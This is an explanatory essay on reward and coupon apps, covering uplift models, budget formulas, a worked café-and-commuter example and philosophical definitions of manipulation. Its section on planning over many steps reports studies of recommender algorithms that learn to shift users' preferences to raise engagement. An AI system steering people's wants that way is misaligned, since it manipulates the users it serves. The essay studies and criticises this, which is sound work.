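# Apps that steer behaviour with rewards and coupons: can they be trusted to serve the public good?

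## How reward apps work and what trusting them would mean

A reward app is a phone app that recommends actions, places or purchases and attaches points, coupons, vouchers or discounts to them. Transport agencies use these apps to shift passengers away from rush hour, and health programmes use them to encourage physical activity. Shops and ride-hailing firms use them to sell more. Many of these apps use records of people's past behaviour to select who gets which offer and when.

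In an invented example, a city's transport agency runs an app for rail passengers. Mira, a commuter, usually catches the crowded 8.10 train. At 7.40 one morning, the app offers her a free coffee at the café beside the station if she takes the 8.50 instead. She has no early meeting and likes coffee, so she takes the later train, and the 8.10 leaves with one fewer passenger.

### Who is involved

Mira is the user. She wants to get to work at a reasonable hour and in some comfort, and she would probably prefer that nobody recorded her movements. The agency is the operator, which runs the app and decides what its algorithm aims at. It wants a less crowded 8.10 train, and it would also like high participation figures to show the council. The café is the funder because it pays for the coffee. It wants customers, ideally new ones who also buy a pastry. The bystanders, who may never have opened the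 app, are the passengers on both trains, Mira's colleagues and the rival café across the road.

Researchers on recommender systems (software that ranks options for each user, usually from data on past behaviour) use a similar but longer list of parties. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers of the recommended items, and the organisation that runs the system. It adds people further up and down the chain, and third parties such as regulators. It also notes that an online shop may want both satisfied customers and bigger shopping baskets, and that customers need not share the second aim.

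Somebody has to pay for rewards, and schemes differ on who does. *Acceptable Planning* (2019), a study of travel advice for cities, describes the American scheme IncenTrip as distributing money from government programmes so that each dollar buys the largest environmental effect, while travellers in another American scheme, TriPod, spend their points at local businesses. A café that gains from every redeemed coupon has a reason to want more redemptions, regardless of their effect on train travel. When a retailer mails out its own coupons, it both runs and funds the scheme.

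### From data to coupon and back

The agency can make Mira its offer only because it holds data on her. Taps at the ticket gates would be enough to show that she usually takes the 8.10. Some schemes collect much more. *How (Not) to Incentivize Sustainable Mobility* (2024) describes a two-month Swiss contest for greener travel. In the invitation, the organisers told participants to install a tracking app and let it read their location even while it ran in the background. They also warned that the company behind the app might keep collecting data after the contest unless participants deactivated the app. Participants who wanted their data erased had to request it in writing.

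Next, the app predicts how likely a person is to act with a given offer and without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person at the same time. *SACO* (2025), a paper on coupons in online shopping, lists this among the field's main difficulties, along with the way earlier coupons change how people respond to later ones. In the field's usual method, a model predicts each user's response to each coupon, and an optimisation routine then allocates the coupons to maximise revenue.

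*Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) describes a working system of this type at a large American home-decor retailer with more than 20 million customers. Every day each customer gets an email with a coupon for 10, 12, 15, 17 or 20 per cent off. A model estimates the chance of a purchase at each discount from data such as the date the customer joined, visits to the website, emails opened and discounts already received. The software picks the discount with the highest expected revenue. Suppose a customer has a 4 per cent chance of buying at the smallest discount and a 6 per cent chance at the largest. For every $100 of goods, the small coupon brings in $3.60 on average and the large one $4.80, so the software sends the large one. Each day an employee adjusts one setting to make discounts more or less generous overall, depending on the budget.

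The offer then has to reach the user, and the user has to collect the reward. Singapore has a scheme close to the invented one, and its rules show how much can depend on this stage. According to SimplyGo's *Travel Smart Journeys*, the public guide to the Land Transport Authority programme, commuters in the north-east earn points worth 80 per cent of the fare when they take certain buses instead of the train on weekday mornings. They also earn points on bus rides that connect with a free off-peak train trip. A $1.28 journey earns 102 points, worth $1.02. But travellers can redeem points only in blocks of 500, and points lapse six months after the month of the award. Someone who makes four such trips and stops gets nothing, while a fifth trip would have brought $5. The formula is public and the same for everybody, so commuters can check their own rewards, which a personalised offer does not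 allow.

Finally, the result goes back into the data. Mira took the later train, so the next version of the model will rate her as someone who responds to coffee. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) calls this cycle a feedback loop, in which users' choices train the system, the system influences their next choices, and those choices train it again. The loop can go wrong without anyone intending it. If the agency offers coffee only to office workers, its records will not show how nurses or cleaners would have responded, and the retrained model may well favour office workers again. The retailer's arrangement partly remedies this because, as Baek and colleagues report, a small group of customers receives a randomly drawn discount each day, which yields data that the model's earlier choices have not shaped.

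### Incentives, nudges and deceptive design

An incentive is a reward or penalty that changes what an option is worth to the person. A nudge alters behaviour by changing how options are presented, without banning any of them or changing their cost much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein (2018) counts reminders and GPS devices as nudges, but not subsidies, taxes or fines.

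By that test Mira's coupon is an incentive, because a free coffee makes the 8.50 worth more to her. Whether the way the agency delivers the coffee is a nudge is a separate question. *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism* (Hansen, 2016) illustrates the difference with a survey that has 500 potential respondents and a budget of $500. The organiser can promise everyone a dollar or give everyone a ticket in a draw for an iPad. The two are worth the same on average, and a perfectly rational person who was indifferent to risk would treat them alike. Real people respond more to the ticket, partly because they overrate small chances, so the lottery form is a nudge, while the prize itself is an incentive.

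The coffee offer also combines an incentive with nudges. A message at 7.40, when Mira already has her coat on, may work better than the same message the night before, and "Your free coffee is waiting" may work better than "$4 off". Targeting is harder to classify because most targeted offers are both a nudge and an incentive. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020) classifies the ordering of options as one nudge and the display of only some of them as another, so an app that shows Mira one café out of nine is nudging her towards it. But giving Mira a coupon and not her neighbour also means charging them different prices, which is an incentive. An operator can't avoid nudging by presenting options neutrally, since any screen has to put something first.

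The line between the two categories blurs when the sums are small. Hansen asks how a 5-cent charge on plastic bags, which Sunstein counts as a nudge, differs from a 5-dollar charge. He proposes working out how a perfectly rational person would respond and counting as the nudge whatever pushes real behaviour away from that response. This seems the right test for reward apps, where points are often worth very little. If thousands of commuters change their behaviour when offered seven cents' worth of points, something other than the money is probably causing the change.

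Neither word makes clear whose interest the influence serves. Jesse and Jannach note that on a strict reading of Thaler and Sunstein, a nudge must benefit the person nudged, which would exclude airline websites that steer passengers into extras they don't need. The looser usage is more useful for describing apps funded by several parties, because it leaves open who benefits.

Deceptive design, also known as dark patterns, means an interface that pushes people into choices they would not otherwise make. *Dark commercial patterns*, a guide from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, lists false urgency, preselected options and obstacles to cancelling among the common tactics. A reward app could use all of them. "Only two coffees left" is deceptive if there are two hundred, even though the coffee is real and free. The European Commission wants to outlaw false scarcity claims about products;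 its proposed Digital Fairness Act would also require clearer pricing where people pay in virtual in-app currencies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). Philosophers disagree about whether an honest but cleverly timed coupon can also be manipulative.

### What "the public good" means here

The public good here means benefits to users, as the users themselves judge them, and benefits to other people, such as a less crowded train or cleaner air. Letting users judge their own benefits follows Thaler and Sunstein, who write in their book of making choosers better off "as judged by themselves". Hansen notes that in earlier work they wanted welfare measured as objectively as possible. Their later standard suits reward apps better, because an operator can measure how long Mira waited, but only she knows whether the coffee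 made up for it.

One component can be present without the other. Pedreschi and colleagues give the example of navigation services, which suggest routes that make sense for each driver but can produce chaos when too many drivers follow them. Mira's case is the reverse, because she takes the delay and the passengers on the 8.10 get most of the benefit. If the coffee is worth more to her than forty minutes, nobody has lost and the coupon compensates her fairly. If a false countdown rushed her into accepting, the public may still gain while she loses. Total benefit might even be higher in the second case, so counting standing passengers cannot show whether the app treats people properly.

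Somebody also has to decide which benefits count. At present, the people who build the system mostly make that decision, a practice Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) criticise in *Recommending With, Not For*. Users typically come in late, as test subjects whose clicks show which of the designers' ideas works best. The paper argues for making users and other affected people co-designers who help set the goals and judge the results. For the rail app, that would mean asking shift workers, and perhaps the café owner across the road, before deciding what to optimise.

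### Three questions of trust

Asking whether people can trust a reward app runs together several things that need different evidence.

Whether a reward app can be trusted depends partly on whether its objective matches its stated purpose. The objective is the quantity an algorithm is set to maximise, and it has to be something a computer can count. Redeemed coupons are easy to count. Reduced crowding is much harder to measure, because it depends on what passengers would have done without the offer. An agency that settles for counting redemptions will end up buying coffee for people who were taking the 8.50 anyway, and its figures will still look good. Commercial operators' objectives often do match their stated purpose. *Next Best Action* (Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for targeting ride coupons at the ride-hailing firm Lyft, and its stated goal is the long-run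 business value of each customer. The problem arises when an app advertises one aim and also pursues another. Mixed aims are not improper in themselves, and *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024) accepts that a system with a societal mission may also pursue economic goals. But operators seldom disclose that their aims are mixed. Burke and colleagues found a statement at the bottom of a Spotify help page that commercial considerations may influence its recommendations, and they describe even that much openness as rare.

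A well-chosen purpose does not guarantee that the app will achieve it without undue harm. Hardly anyone may change trains for a coffee, or so many may do so that the 8.50 becomes the crowded one. The app can harm users through lost privacy or wasted time, people who never get the good offers, or bystanders. Whether a harm is undue is a judgement that measurement alone can't settle. A rival café's lost sale is ordinary competition, but keeping location records for years after the scheme ends is harder to excuse.

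Trust in a reward app depends partly on whether outsiders can check and correct it. Sunstein, who is friendlier to official nudging than most, still wants it constrained by transparency, public debate and independent monitoring, including continuing evaluation of how nudges work in practice. He adds that private actors nudge too and often profit from exploiting people's biases, so the case for checks on them is surely no weaker. Such checks are hard to carry out without access to the platforms' data. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) observes that platforms routinely run controlled experiments on their own users and restrict outside researchers' access to the results. Ramachandiran and colleagues call their coupon system auditable by design, and it does show how much each budget limit or fairness rule reduces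 long-term value, but the people in a position to read those figures are the firm's own managers, not outsiders.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Randomised trials are the best guide to whether an offer changes behaviour. Researchers give the offer to some people, withhold it from a randomly chosen control group, and compare the two groups. Pappalardo and colleagues stress a weakness that matters for crowding, which is that people in the control group still live among people who got the offer. If coupons make the 8.10 train a little less crowded, passengers without coupons have more reason to stay on it, so the comparison will overstate how much the scheme reduced crowding. Trials also tend to be short, and their participants may not resemble the rest of the city.

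Firms often use old records to estimate the effect of a new coupon policy before trying it. Ramachandiran and colleagues estimate on that basis that the ride-coupon method would raise customer value by 19 per cent, and they treat the figure as grounds for a live test. Observing systems in use can cover millions of people and years of behaviour, but cause is hard to separate from coincidence in such data. Commuters who redeem coffee coupons, for example, may just be the ones with flexible jobs.

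Simulations can model a whole city using the app, which no trial could do, and anyone can rerun them with different settings. Their results depend on the modellers' assumptions about how people respond, and Pedreschi and colleagues warn that such models are poor at revealing consequences nobody thought of. Case histories are better at revealing such consequences. They can show that a particular failure happened and how, but not how common it is.

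Surveys record what people say they would accept, but people may answer differently when a notification arrives on their phone. Defining what makes a coupon manipulative requires philosophical argument, since no trial can settle that. Researchers can then use the other methods to estimate how many coupons fit the definition.

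## What the coupon-allocating algorithm is built to do

### Uplift and the budget

Most coupon-allocating software starts by estimating uplift, which is how much an offer changes the chance that someone takes an action. Someone who visits a café every morning will very probably visit tomorrow, and a coupon can hardly make that likelier, so the uplift is small. An ordinary predictive model would still put that person near the top of the mailing list, because it estimates only the chance of a visit. Marketers therefore need a separate model of the offer's effect, which they usually train on a randomised experiment, as Zhao and Harinen explain in *Uplift Modeling for Multiple Treatments with Cost Optimization* (2019), written at the ride-hailing firm Uber.

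The coupon also costs money. Let p0 be a person's chance of visiting without the coupon and p1 the chance with it. Let v be the value of an extra visit and c the cost of the coupon, which the shop pays only if the person comes. The expected gain from making the offer to that person is

v(p1 − p0) − c·p1

The shop earns v only on extra visits, but it pays c on every visit, including those that would have happened anyway. The algorithm must choose the people whose gains have the largest total within the budget. Zhao and Harinen use this structure and add a small fixed cost for each message. In one campaign they studied, 1.39 per cent of users who received a promotion took up a new product, compared with 0.53 per cent of those who received nothing. The promotion still left the firm worse off than sending nothing, because it cost more than the extra sign-ups were worth.

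Suppose the café beside Mira's station earns a £6 margin on each visit and has one £1 coupon, which it can give to any one of four people.

| Person | Chance of a visit without the coupon | Chance with the coupon | Gain to the café | Gain if only relief of crowding counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.80 | 0.90 | −£0.30 | −£0.90 |
| Occasional visitor | 0.10 | 0.40 | £1.40 | −£0.40 |
| Impulsive buyer | 0.20 | 0.70 | £2.30 | −£0.70 |
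| Peak-hour commuter | 0.05 | 0.20 | £0.70 | £1.30 |

The café picks the impulsive buyer, whose extra visits are worth £3.00 on average and whose coupon is expected to cost £0.70. The regular would bring in £0.60 of extra margin, and the coupon would cost £0.90.

Now suppose the rail agency sets the objective. It counts only the commuter's extra visit, because stopping for coffee means taking a later train, and it values the relief at £10. The commuter's score is then £1.30, and a coupon for anyone else wastes money. Only v has changed, while the predictions and the optimisation are the same as before.

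An app with mixed aims might add the two values together. An extra visit by the commuter would then be worth £16 and give a score of £2.20, still below the impulsive buyer's £2.30. So an operator could truthfully say that its algorithm takes crowding into account, even though the coupon goes to the same customer the café would have chosen.

The best ranking also depends on the form of the budget. With thousands of users, the budget usually limits total spending rather than the number of coupons. The best policy is then to rank people by gain per pound of expected coupon cost and go down the list until the money runs out. On the café's figures, the occasional visitor and the commuter each bring in £3.50 per pound, the impulsive buyer brings in about £3.30, and the regular ranks last under either kind of budget.

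In most published commercial systems, v is the firm's income. *Bi-Level Decision-Focused Causal Learning for Large-Scale Marketing Optimization* (2025) defines the aim as maximising the platform's cumulative revenue under a global budget. Recent technical progress has mostly been in prediction. At the Brazilian food-delivery firm iFood, a language model now estimates how lapsed customers will respond to each discount, separately for lunch and dinner. *LCM-Promo* (2026) reports a month-long randomised test in which the model raised conversions by 1 per cent and cut promotion costs by 6 per cent. Both arms used the same budget and allocation routine, so the gain came entirely from better predictions of customers' responses.

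*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) models a theoretical public counterpart, in which an authority offers each traveller a personal incentive to take public transport instead of the car. The authority minimises expected harm to others, such as pollution, plus the cost of the incentives multiplied by a weight for how much it minds spending. Rearranged, this is the café's formula, with avoided harm as v and the weighted incentive as c.

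### Who gets more and who gets less

An algorithm of this kind gives loyal customers less, because they would have come anyway. In a randomised test of the home-decor retailer's system, Baek and colleagues found that it raised revenue by 4.5 per cent over the older method, which sorted customers into rough groups. The new system sent out about 12 per cent more of the small 12-per-cent-off coupons, yet revenue from them tripled, most likely because they were now reaching people who were going to buy regardless.

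Loyalty did not always count against a customer, though. The best discounts tended to go to people who opened the retailer's emails and had used many coupons before, because the model rated them as the most responsive. People who bought steadily without hunting for bargains lost out.

Ramachandiran and colleagues estimate that a Lyft ride coupon nearly triples the weekly value of one group of lapsed riders who used to spend a lot, but barely changes the value of the company's best riders. Lyft used to give relatively many coupons to its best riders, and the optimised policy shifts some of those coupons to lapsed and new customers.

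In a public scheme, people who already behave well lose out. The authority modelled by Araldo and colleagues offers less to travellers who would take the bus anyway. Araldo and colleagues defend this as fair because the money compensates those who find switching hardest, but a lifelong bus passenger might reasonably disagree. Public schemes have to decide whether to reward only changed behaviour, and the formula strongly favours doing so.

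The algorithm also gives people a reason to appear reluctant to change how they travel. A traveller could drive for a few weeks to be classed as a committed motorist and earn a larger incentive. In earlier models, the traveller only had to report a false type. Araldo and colleagues assume instead that the authority learns from actual trips, so someone faking a preference for driving has to keep driving on days when the train would suit them better. This inconvenience limits what they can gain. They also gain less when the authority finds it harder to tell one type of traveller from another. Simulations using data on Londoners' travel choices illustrated this effect, but no one has tested it on travellers who know there is money at stake.

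The algorithm gives the most offers to the people whose behaviour they change most. *Jointly Optimizing Debiased CTR and Uplift for Coupons Marketing* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese short-video firm Kuaishou that estimates, as a single number for each user, how strongly each additional unit of coupon value raises the chance of a click. The model assumes that this number is positive for everyone, so it cannot represent a user whom coupons make less likely to click.

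Such a number doesn't show why a person responds. A strong response may come from someone who plans purchases around discounts, someone short of money, or someone who struggles to resist an offer. The retailer's model uses 61 features, mainly browsing, purchases, emails and past coupons, and a thrifty shopper and a compulsive one could look much alike in that data. Yet the coupon benefits the thrifty shopper and may well harm the compulsive one. An algorithm can therefore concentrate its offers on vulnerable people even though nobody chose to target them. How often this happens is unclear, because records of clicks and purchases can't show it. Whether exploiting a vulnerable person's response counts as manipulation depends on how one defines manipulation.

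### Measurable stand-ins

Redemptions measure the café's real aim as poorly as they measure the rail agency's. If the café maximised expected redemptions, it would give its coupon to the regular, who has a 0.90 chance of using it, and would lose 30p on average.

Designers can easily give a coupon-allocating algorithm the wrong objective. *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) observes that several recent papers set the objective as the number of conversions among people who received the offer, whether or not the offer caused those conversions.

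Counting only extra purchases is better, but the designer must still choose whether to count purchases, sales value or net benefit. *FunnelCausalNet* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba's mapping service, reports that in hotel coupon and similar campaigns, ranking customers by extra purchases can give a substantially different order from ranking them by extra sales value. *Uplift modeling with continuous treatments* (2024) finds that the software no longer selects some people with high uplift once it optimises for net benefit. *Multi-channel Uplift Policy Learning* (2026) reports a live 14-day randomised test on 300,000 items in which a new allocation method raised the number of orders by 3.5 per cent but lowered total sales value by 2.6 per cent, so whether it succeeded depends on which measure is used.

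Commercial firms can check a stand-in measure against their accounts, but checking is harder when the real aim is a lasting change in behaviour. In *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (2026), a video platform gave users points for posting. The share who posted at least one video during the experiment was 13 to 20 per cent higher than among users offered no points. The platform's stated goal was a habit of creating videos, and it regarded one a week as enough. But on this measure, someone who posts once for the points and then stops counts the same as someone who has acquired the habit. A walking app that pays for steps has the same problem, and its whole purpose is to build a habit.

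Adding a well-intentioned feature to an app does not correct the objective its algorithm is built to pursue. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted to reduce unhealthy late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted short videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to sleep to a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

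The researchers think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched, and that when the campaign revealed this, the algorithm, which was still optimising for engagement, showed them more of it. The randomisation makes the rise itself convincing. Their explanation is less certain, although it fits how the platform's recommendations changed afterwards. The agency running Mira's app could have the same problem if it added messages about quieter trains to a system that still optimised for café visits.

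### Planning over many steps

So far we have treated p0 and p1 as fixed for a person on a given day, but an offer today can change how that person responds next month. An algorithm that optimises only the immediate result ignores this effect, whereas one that uses reinforcement learning takes it into account. Reinforcement learning is a method of finding the sequence of actions with the largest total reward. If some users are more profitable than others, such an algorithm can increase its total reward by making the less profitable users more like the profitable ones.

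Researchers analysed this concern in media recommenders several years before applying it to coupons. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, called it user tampering and distinguished two conditions. Tampering is learnable if the system can influence users' hidden interests and would earn more reward by doing so. The system exploits tampering if its learned policy differs from the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

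Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five artificial users, each receiving 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing news sources. They assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side. With left-wing users, the trained algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their leaning. It then mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, before switching to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It tampered with every user except the centrist. This shows that a standard learning algorithm can find such a strategy when one exists. It isn't evidence of how easily real people polarise, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation into the model.

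In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure induced preference shifts, which are changes in what users want caused by a recommender's own choices. Their simulated users drifted towards preferences that they expected the system to satisfy. Over each run, the planning algorithm produced 7.49 units of engagement and the short-sighted one 5.71. Carroll and colleagues then scored the same choices by users' original preferences. The short-sighted algorithm's score fell to 1.99, so short-sightedness reduced the problem without removing it. The planner's score fell to −0.08, which means its users were enjoying content that they would originally have found worthless on balance.

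As a remedy, Carroll and colleagues proposed penalising departures from "safe shifts", which are changes in preferences that the designers have some reason to trust. An example is how preferences would change if the system recommended items at random. With the penalty, the planner's engagement fell to 5.28, while its score by the users' original preferences rose to 6.21. They deliberately built a setting that rewarded manipulation, and they warn that the results may not carry over to real users.

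Researchers who study coupons for business have since reached a similar idea, usually without treating it as a danger. Ramachandiran and colleagues (2026) sort Lyft's riders into eight groups by how recently and how often they ride and how much they spend, then estimate how a coupon changes a rider's chance of moving between groups. For one group of promising riders, a coupon more than doubled the chance of joining the firm's best customers. When their policy considers only immediate effects, it favours dormant riders, who respond strongly at once. When it plans ahead, it spends more on new riders because "habit formation compounds into higher lifetime value", and it performs 8 per cent better in estimates from past records.

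If a riding habit counts as a preference, this policy would probably meet Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for exploitation, because it would make different offers if those offers did not change people. Meeting the test does not make the policy harmful. A new rider may have found a service that makes life easier, or may have stopped walking short distances. The ride records look the same in both cases, and the objective rewards both equally.

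A planner can also profit from changing customers' expectations. Baek and colleagues found that a generous recent discount makes customers less responsive to the next one. They built a model in which customers remember the best discount of the past few days, and proved that the most profitable long-run policy lowers customers' expectations by repeating poor offers until the memory fades, then makes a better offer. With a three-day memory, a cycle might run 15, 15, 15, 12, 12, 12 and then 20 per cent off.

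The evidence for the memory effect comes from 150,000 customers who received random coupons for 11 days. In nearly every comparison, they bought more often when their recent offers had been poor. But the results ranged from a slightly lower purchase rate to one more than twice as high, and over 99.9 per cent of the daily records contained no purchase. It seems fairly safe to say that the effect exists, but its size is uncertain.

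The cycling policy remains theoretical. The software the retailer uses optimises only the next day's revenue, although it also tends to give a customer a smaller discount after a generous one. The only results for Lyft's planning method come from past data. The published coupon work therefore shows that habits and expectations respond to offers and that a planner could profit from this. It does not show a deployed coupon system changing what people want in the way the media simulations describe, and such a change would be hard to detect from purchase records.

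One way to reduce the risk is to avoid long-range planning. Araldo and colleagues do this for their public authority for the sake of transparency. They want citizens to be able to understand the rule, so each type of traveller gets an incentive that the authority can announce in advance. Another way is to plan within limits. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence", which caps how far a system may shift a person's preferences in one step and in total, measured against how they would have developed under a baseline policy. How well this works depends on the baseline. Random recommendations are an odd substitute for having no recommender. A reward app can use a better baseline, a control group that never gets offers, to show how habits develop without them.

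### Putting welfare into the objective

A more direct reply is to change what the algorithm maximises. In the café example, the score leaves out the impulsive buyer's own view of the visit. Suppose each extra visit caused the buyer regret worth £1.80. Subtracting that from the £6 margin lowers the buyer's score to £1.40, level with the occasional visitor. If the regret were any greater, the coupon would go to someone else. The calculation is easy once the £1.80 is known, but the café's till doesn't record it. Zhao and Harinen do allow for inconvenience to users, but their example is an annoyed customer who unsubscribes, which is a cost to the firm.

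In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) consider apps that suggest places to go. They define a trip's net utility as the benefit of the activity minus the time and money spent getting there. Ordinary recommenders tend to neglect travel time and expense, so they may send someone across town to a highly rated restaurant when a nearby café would have been better. A voucher could worsen this by making the restaurant more tempting without shortening the journey.

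Uğurel and Yabe test two rules for when a system should recommend a place. One requires the chance that the trip will be worth making to exceed a threshold. The other requires the user's expected regret, compared with the best available alternative, to be small enough. If no place qualifies, the system recommends nothing and the user chooses alone. A stricter threshold blocks more bad suggestions but also withholds more good ones, so the best setting is somewhere between the strictest and the most lenient.

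Uğurel and Yabe tested the rules on 250 simulated travellers in an artificial city, using 59 days to train the recommenders and one to assess them. With a standard recommender, 39.7 per cent of users ended up worse off than if they had chosen for themselves, while 43.8 per cent gained. The regret rule cut the share harmed to 31.3 per cent and raised average net utility from 0.089 to 0.242. Their paper puts the fall in harm at roughly 30 per cent, but its own figures give about 21 per cent. Even a recommender with perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes harmed 27.8 per cent, partly because it ignored congestion.

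The researchers could calculate these numbers only because they wrote each traveller's utility function themselves. With real people, nobody can observe how the evening would have gone without the suggestion. Uğurel and Yabe point out that choices are also a poor guide to welfare, because people give in to temptation and stick with habits when better options are available. An app could ask users afterwards whether the trip was worth it, but only people who went and chose to reply would answer, and a free coffee may well bias their answers. A randomly chosen group without offers would help if the app asked both groups how satisfied they were instead of just counting their visits.

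The rules also face a commercial obstacle because they make fewer recommendations. The regret rule made none on 45 per cent of occasions and the stricter version of the other rule made none on 62 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the standard recommender. An operator that earns money per visit therefore has a reason to set the threshold low.

Serving a user's own welfare is not enough to serve the public good either. An app that followed Uğurel and Yabe's rules would score each trip by its effect on the traveller, so it would never suggest a later train to Mira unless the wait suited her. The authority in Araldo and colleagues' paper instead minimises harm to others and the cost of incentives, and it considers a traveller's satisfaction only where it affects their choice of transport. A reward app for crowded trains would need to count both the traveller's welfare and the harm to others,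 and somebody would have to decide how many minutes of Mira's time a free space on the 8.10 train is worth.

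## When a reward counts as manipulation

An app can pursue a good goal by objectionable means. Critics of personalised steering usually call such means manipulative, and by this they mean tactics that people meet in daily life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* distinguishes these everyday tactics from the wholesale reprogramming of minds discussed in debates about free will.

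Philosophers disagree about which everyday tactics count as manipulation, and about whether the word itself implies that a tactic is wrong. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, Sunstein advises separating three questions: what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might still be justified.

### Rival definitions

An influential paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it. Persuasion offers reasons and coercion removes acceptable alternatives, but both happen openly. On this account, putting salad at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative because it works without diners noticing, while a nutrition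 label is not because it helps people think. A doctor's advert on a health website is harmless, but a psychiatrist's advert becomes manipulative if it is shown to people suspected of having depression at the hours when they probably feel worst.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that people can be manipulated even when they notice it. In one of his examples, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. The tactic is obvious, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another, a marketing expert approaching 30 knows exactly why she is seeing adverts for baby products, yet she begins to doubt whether she should stay childless. Klenk also argues that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim notices it. Whether a salesman manipulates would then depend on how alert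 the customer is, and governments might find it easier to educate customers than to restrain salesmen.

Klenk argues that people act manipulatively when they try to get someone to do something and disregard whether their method reveals any reasons for doing it. He first called this "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) prefers "indifference" because manipulators often plan carefully. He also applies the idea to systems. A recommender that selects whatever keeps people watching is manipulative on this view, even if nobody meant any harm, because its choices are not aimed at showing viewers why a video is worth their time. Klenk does not regard manipulation as wrong by definition, and suspects that parents may often permissibly manipulate young children.

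Klenk's definition of manipulation is very broad. App designers commonly test several versions of a message and keep whichever gets the best response. Under this definition, the winning message seems to be manipulative even if it plainly states the price, because the designers would have used a misleading one if it had done better.

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. He deliberately leaves "sufficiently" open and treats manipulation as a matter of degree. Telling people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple is mildly manipulative if the risk will rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, because the wording is much more alarming than the numbers. Sunstein thinks it might still be justified if it saved enough lives. He suggests that a common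 sign of manipulation is that people justly feel betrayed when they learn the full story. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective choice. This shifts the focus from how much the target reflected to how the influencer treated them.

"Hypernudge", coined by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, is a neutral term for a technique that may or may not be wrong. Susser and Grimaldi (2021), in *Measuring Automated Influence*, explain it as a digital nudge that draws on a detailed personal profile and adapts to each user. A cafeteria arranges its shelves the same way for everybody, while an app can arrange its options differently for each person and change them after every response. If Mira ignores a message at 7.40, the app can try 7.25 the next day. Such steering makes manipulation easier, but a patient might be glad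 of medicine reminders that adapt to her day.

None of these definitions was written mainly with payment in mind. *Strings Attached*, by the political theorist Ruth Grant, is about incentives and treats them as a form of power as well as a kind of trade. Grant judges an offer by whether its purpose is legitimate, whether people respond to it voluntarily, and what it does to their character. By the last test, an occasional coffee for taking a later train looks harmless, but paying people for every walk might teach them to see walking as a chore.

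### The argument against reward apps

These ideas combine into a fairly simple argument:

- Reward apps hide how they target people.
- Their targeting exploits known weaknesses.
- It serves the operator's ends.
- Reward apps therefore undermine autonomy, which is people's capacity to make their own decisions for reasons they recognise as theirs.

Sax (2021), in *Optimization of what?*, makes an argument of this type about for-profit health apps such as the calorie counter MyFitnessPal and the meditation app Headspace. In Sax's definition, manipulators act intentionally and use other people for their own ends, considering those people's interests only when doing so serves those ends. They target characteristics they can exploit, and they never disclose what they are doing. All of these conditions must be met for something to count as manipulation.

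### Hidden targeting

The obvious objection to calling a coupon manipulative is that anyone can see it and ignore it. *Commercial Online Choice Architecture* (Nys and Engelen, 2022) is otherwise harshly critical of commercial apps, but it classes incentives as open influences because people have to be aware of an incentive for it to work.

But users can see a coupon without knowing why they got it. Mira doesn't know that the app offered her a free coffee because she rarely refuses one, chose 7.40 because she is usually in a hurry then, and offered her neighbour nothing. Susser and colleagues add that people stop noticing technology they use every day, so a regular user will tend to think about the offer and forget the system that arranged it. An offer's conditions can also be unclear. Sunstein (2025) observes in *Epilogue*, the close of a book on manipulation, that manipulators put friction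 in people's way and hide important features of the situation. A scheme whose points are easy to earn but tedious to redeem could fit that description.

Many apps hide their targeting, but this supports a charge of manipulation only where the hidden part influences the user's decision. If Mira would have accepted the same coffee offer from a poster on the platform, the secret selection determined whether she got the offer but did not interfere with her decision about it. The selection may be intrusive, or unfair to the neighbour, but it is hard to call it manipulation of Mira. Hidden timing could support that charge if the offer works only because it reaches her when she is flustered.

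Knowing about an influence does not always protect people from it. Sax imagines a former Headspace data scientist who uses the app, knows how it finds users' vulnerabilities, and still responds when it targets hers. On the view that manipulation is hidden influence, she is no longer being manipulated, because she can allow for the influence when she decides. Sax thinks this view misses what is wrong, which is building a system to search for such vulnerabilities. If Sax is right, a notice explaining the targeting would not fully solve the problem, even if users understood it well.

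### Weaknesses and wants

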